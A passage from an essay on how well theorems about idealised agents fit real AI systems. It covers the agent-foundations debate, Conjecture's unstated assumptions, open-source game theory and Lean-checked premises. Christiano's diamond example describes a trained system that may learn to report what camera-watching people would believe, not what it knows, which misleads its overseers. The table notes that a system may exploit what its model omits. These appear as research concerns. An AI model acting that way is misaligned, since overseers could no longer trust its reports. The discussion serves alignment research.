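But physicists can calculate how much ignoring friction matters. A block sliding down a slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ without friction, and at g(sin θ − μ cos θ) with a coefficient of friction μ. On a 30-degree slope, μ = 0.05 reduces the acceleration by about 9%, while μ = 0.6 keeps a block at rest from sliding. We seldom have a formula like this for an idealisation about agents, although Cifuentes's bound for agents that randomise is one.

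Another defence is that theorists can start with assumptions weak enough to be true of our world, prove what follows, test it, and only then build stronger theorems on it. On this view, if a theorem's assumptions are false of our world, the theorist chose them badly. The procedure is sensible, but it makes experiments essential.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives experiments a much smaller role. He finds it hard to think of one that would help his current research, because powerful agents don't exist and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He also thinks existing AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better. He compares this with the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without knowing about transistors.

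*Agent foundations* also cites cosmologists, who can't intervene in the early universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first detonations mostly right. These precedents are weaker than they look, because cosmologists had telescopes and nuclear physicists measured reactions in the laboratory before anyone built a bomb.

An anonymous critic replied that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, a great many similar-looking models don't, and we can tell them apart only by testing them against the world. We remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. The critic also pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of partly agent-like system, people and current AI models. If a theory describes neither, it is hard to see why it would describe the first powerful AI systems,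 which may be just as messy.

Another commenter replied that relativity and Turing machines began with this kind of thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because people went on to test and correct them. Altair then clarified that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and intends to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he didn't yet have a theory to test, and he said it might take a few more years.

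Two commenters also doubted the essay's claim that Alan Turing developed his theory so that people could build better computers. They thought Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history. If the commenters are right, Turing's work still shows that a theory can fit machines nobody has built, but it is poor evidence that researchers can set out to find such a theory and succeed.

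Nate Showell made the criticism more specific by saying that the field had persistently failed to produce any "bridge between idealized models and real-world system[s]". Cole Wyeth offered a counterexample. He had used the prior of the ideal agent AIXI to predict that language models, given only the examples in their prompt, could forecast data drawn from that prior reasonably well. An experiment apparently supported this prediction, though he described the connection as very loose.

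So Showell's claim is too strong, but the existing links between proofs and real systems are limited. Richens and colleagues tested a theorem's prediction experimentally, but on small agents with world models already built in. It is also becoming harder to maintain that there is nothing relevant to experiment on. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Algebraic World Model* that a system based on a language model cleared all 25 public games in a benchmark that reveals neither the rules nor the goals. A theory of how agents learn about unfamiliar environments should be relevant to such a system.

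Richard Ngo has moved in the other direction. The critic quoted his earlier warning about elegant equations that depend on unjustified simplifications. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Assumptions that nobody states

Readers can dispute an assumption only if they notice it. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without comment, and gives reasons to doubt that each one holds for powerful AI.

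| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Boundedness: we can estimate the limits of the problem | We know no useful limit on how strongly an AI system could change the world |
| Direct access: we can experiment on the thing itself | The systems of most concern don't exist yet |
| Iteration: we can fail safely and try again | One failure could be catastrophic |
| Relaxed ergodicity: present behaviour is a good guide to the future | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes likely |
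| Closedness: we can study the system apart from its surroundings | The system may exploit whatever the model leaves out |
| Newtonian reactions: interventions have straightforward effects | The system may reach the same result by another route |

Computer security has many examples of the fifth problem. For example, an attacker may learn a secret from a processor's power consumption, which formal models of the software usually omit. The failures can also reinforce one another. If nothing limits the damage from a first attempt, we can't safely iterate, so we can't rely on studying powerful systems directly once they exist.

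Conjecture warns against assuming a bound just because it makes a theorem provable. It suggests instead solving the problem without a bound, finding evidence for one, or enforcing one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's sealed room is an attempt to enforce one, since its walls are meant to make the theorem's assumption true. An enforced bound is still an assumption, but engineers can inspect whatever enforces it.

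The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has another way to avoid convenient assumptions. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing a way to train an AI system and then looking for a plausible story in which the trained system is badly misaligned. If he finds one, he treats the proposal as a failure and tries to improve it, even if he can't show that the story is likely.

In an example from his later work with colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond. Developers want it to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on answers from people who watch the cameras. The system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to report what a person would believe after watching the cameras. The two rules give the same answer whenever the people are right, so training examples with correct answers can't distinguish between them. This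 ambiguity is enough for the proposal to fail, even if most systems would learn the first rule.

One objection is that this method allows too few assumptions about the world. In the two-doors example, it would rule out every agent, including agents that would do well in a real building with a sign on the safe door. Christiano's requirement that the story be plausible allows some assumptions, but which ones depends on the judgment of whoever decides which stories are plausible.

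The method is still a good way to find out what a guarantee requires. If every proposal fails because of the same scenario, we can ask which fact about the world would rule that scenario out. In the two-door example, a reliable sign would be enough, so someone can look for one or put one up.

### Listing what the proof uses

Authors can help readers judge a theorem by listing the features of the agent that its proof uses. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) does this in open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's source code. The agents in the paper play the prisoner's dilemma once. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

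When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. The code guarantees that a short enough proof of cooperation would cause cooperation. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Still, each program seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

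The proof requires agents to have three abilities. They must be able to express beliefs about numbers and computable functions, using abbreviations where necessary. They must have a procedure for deriving beliefs from other beliefs. They must also be able to represent those derivations and refer to how much time or space they take. Critch and colleagues say we shouldn't expect agents without these abilities to behave as the theorems predict. They expect many highly general reasoners to have them, since each ability would let a reasoner derive more.

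They also identify features that the proof doesn't need. Their programs try every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but the theorem holds for any search order. The theorem also has a version for agents that randomise. Such an agent cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least ½ and k is large, two of these agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

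Besides the three abilities, each agent needs the other's true code and a sound proof system, and k, the maximum proof length in characters, must be large enough. A related program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. With k = 10, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection fits into ten characters. With k = 1,000,000,000, it finds a proof and defects. Two advanced AI systems could have all three abilities and still be too complicated for either to prove anything useful about the other. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC wouldn't reward an opponent whose code it can't analyse efficiently.

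A match between DUPOC and CUPOD also shows how a symmetry argument can fail. The programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but this isn't a true symmetry because exchanging the words in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that both use. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that exactly one of them will cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they leave the question open.

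### Machine-checked premises

Writing a model in a proof assistant can help separate false premises from faulty reasoning. Pan and colleagues built a system that explores a game and writes its guesses about the rules as small programs. It tests every guess against every recorded move, and must revise or withdraw any guess that the record contradicts before exploring further. It then organises the remaining rules, translates them into Lean, and tries to prove that a level can or can't be won.

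To test proofs of impossibility, the researchers modified two levels of a game so that each budget was one less than the minimum needed to win (18 instead of 19 on one level, and 35 instead of 36 on the other). In all six runs, the system produced a Lean-checked proof that its model of the level was impossible to win. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra produced no such proofs in twelve runs with ordinary coding tools. The system used Opus 5.5, so its advantage over that model came from the added method.

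All six proofs were valid, but two relied on false rules. On the first level, one model gave 20 as the minimum budget needed to win because it omitted the rule that the player's block can collect fuel by growing onto it. On the second level, another model gave 47 because it explained a failed shot by limited range when the terrain was the cause. Both models still led to the true conclusion that the level was impossible within its budget. But if the first level's budget had been 19, the first model would have yielded an equally valid proof that a winnable level was impossible.

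The researchers then told the system only that a more efficient win existed. Within four more attempts on each level, it found the false rules, corrected them and proved the right bounds. In a separate test, they planted one false rule in a model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move on which the model and the game disagreed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the model and the proof, and in 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used. Telling it exactly which rule was false raised the number of successes only to 30. This is good evidence that listing a proof's premises helps people or machines find a false one.

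Explicit rules can also reveal that the world has changed. When the researchers altered a hidden mechanism in another game, all 4,031 new moves they tested violated the rules the system had learned earlier.

Pan and colleagues show that an impossibility proof about a model carries over to the real game if the model reproduces every optimal way of winning, even if it is wrong about other things. They compared their models with the game's own program and established that five of the six proofs extend to the real game. Nobody has such a program for a hospital or a power grid. Pan and colleagues state that Lean guarantees only what follows from the premises, and that the premises themselves have to be tested by interacting with the environment. They also haven't tried the method where outcomes are random or feedback is delayed.

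*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to trace what depends on each assumption. It covers algorithms that make language models more efficient to run, rather than theorems about agents. The system rewrote 89 published algorithms as proofs with explicit assumptions. It can change one assumption, re-prove only the statements that depend on it, and generate a new program.

One group of these algorithms uses a small language model to draft several pieces of text, which a large model then checks all at once. The basic method always drafts the same number of pieces, and a later one lets the number vary. In the rewritten proof, only the claim about how much computation the method needs depends on the number being fixed. The proof that the output has the same probabilities as the large model's own output holds even when the number varies.

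The system found a higher-scoring variant of each of the 26 algorithms it started from, although the smallest gains were within the noise of the benchmark. With equal budgets, it scored 79.3 on one task, compared with 79.7 for a system that edits programs directly. So searching through assumptions didn't produce clearly better algorithms than direct editing, but it made it possible to attribute each gain to a particular change.

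A similar map of which proof steps depend on which assumptions would be useful for theorems about agents. For the original world-model proof, it would show that dropping determinism requires a new argument about how the observer interprets the agent's bets, but doesn't change how the bets are constructed.

Sadalski and colleagues state a narrower limit than Pan and colleagues do, but it has the same source. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the problem, and a person still has to confirm that the statement describes the problem researchers want to solve. The list of assumptions also isn't unique, because a language model decides how to divide each algorithm into assumptions. Some assumptions may remain implicit, and Sadalski and colleagues haven't measured how much the list would change if they formalised the algorithms again.
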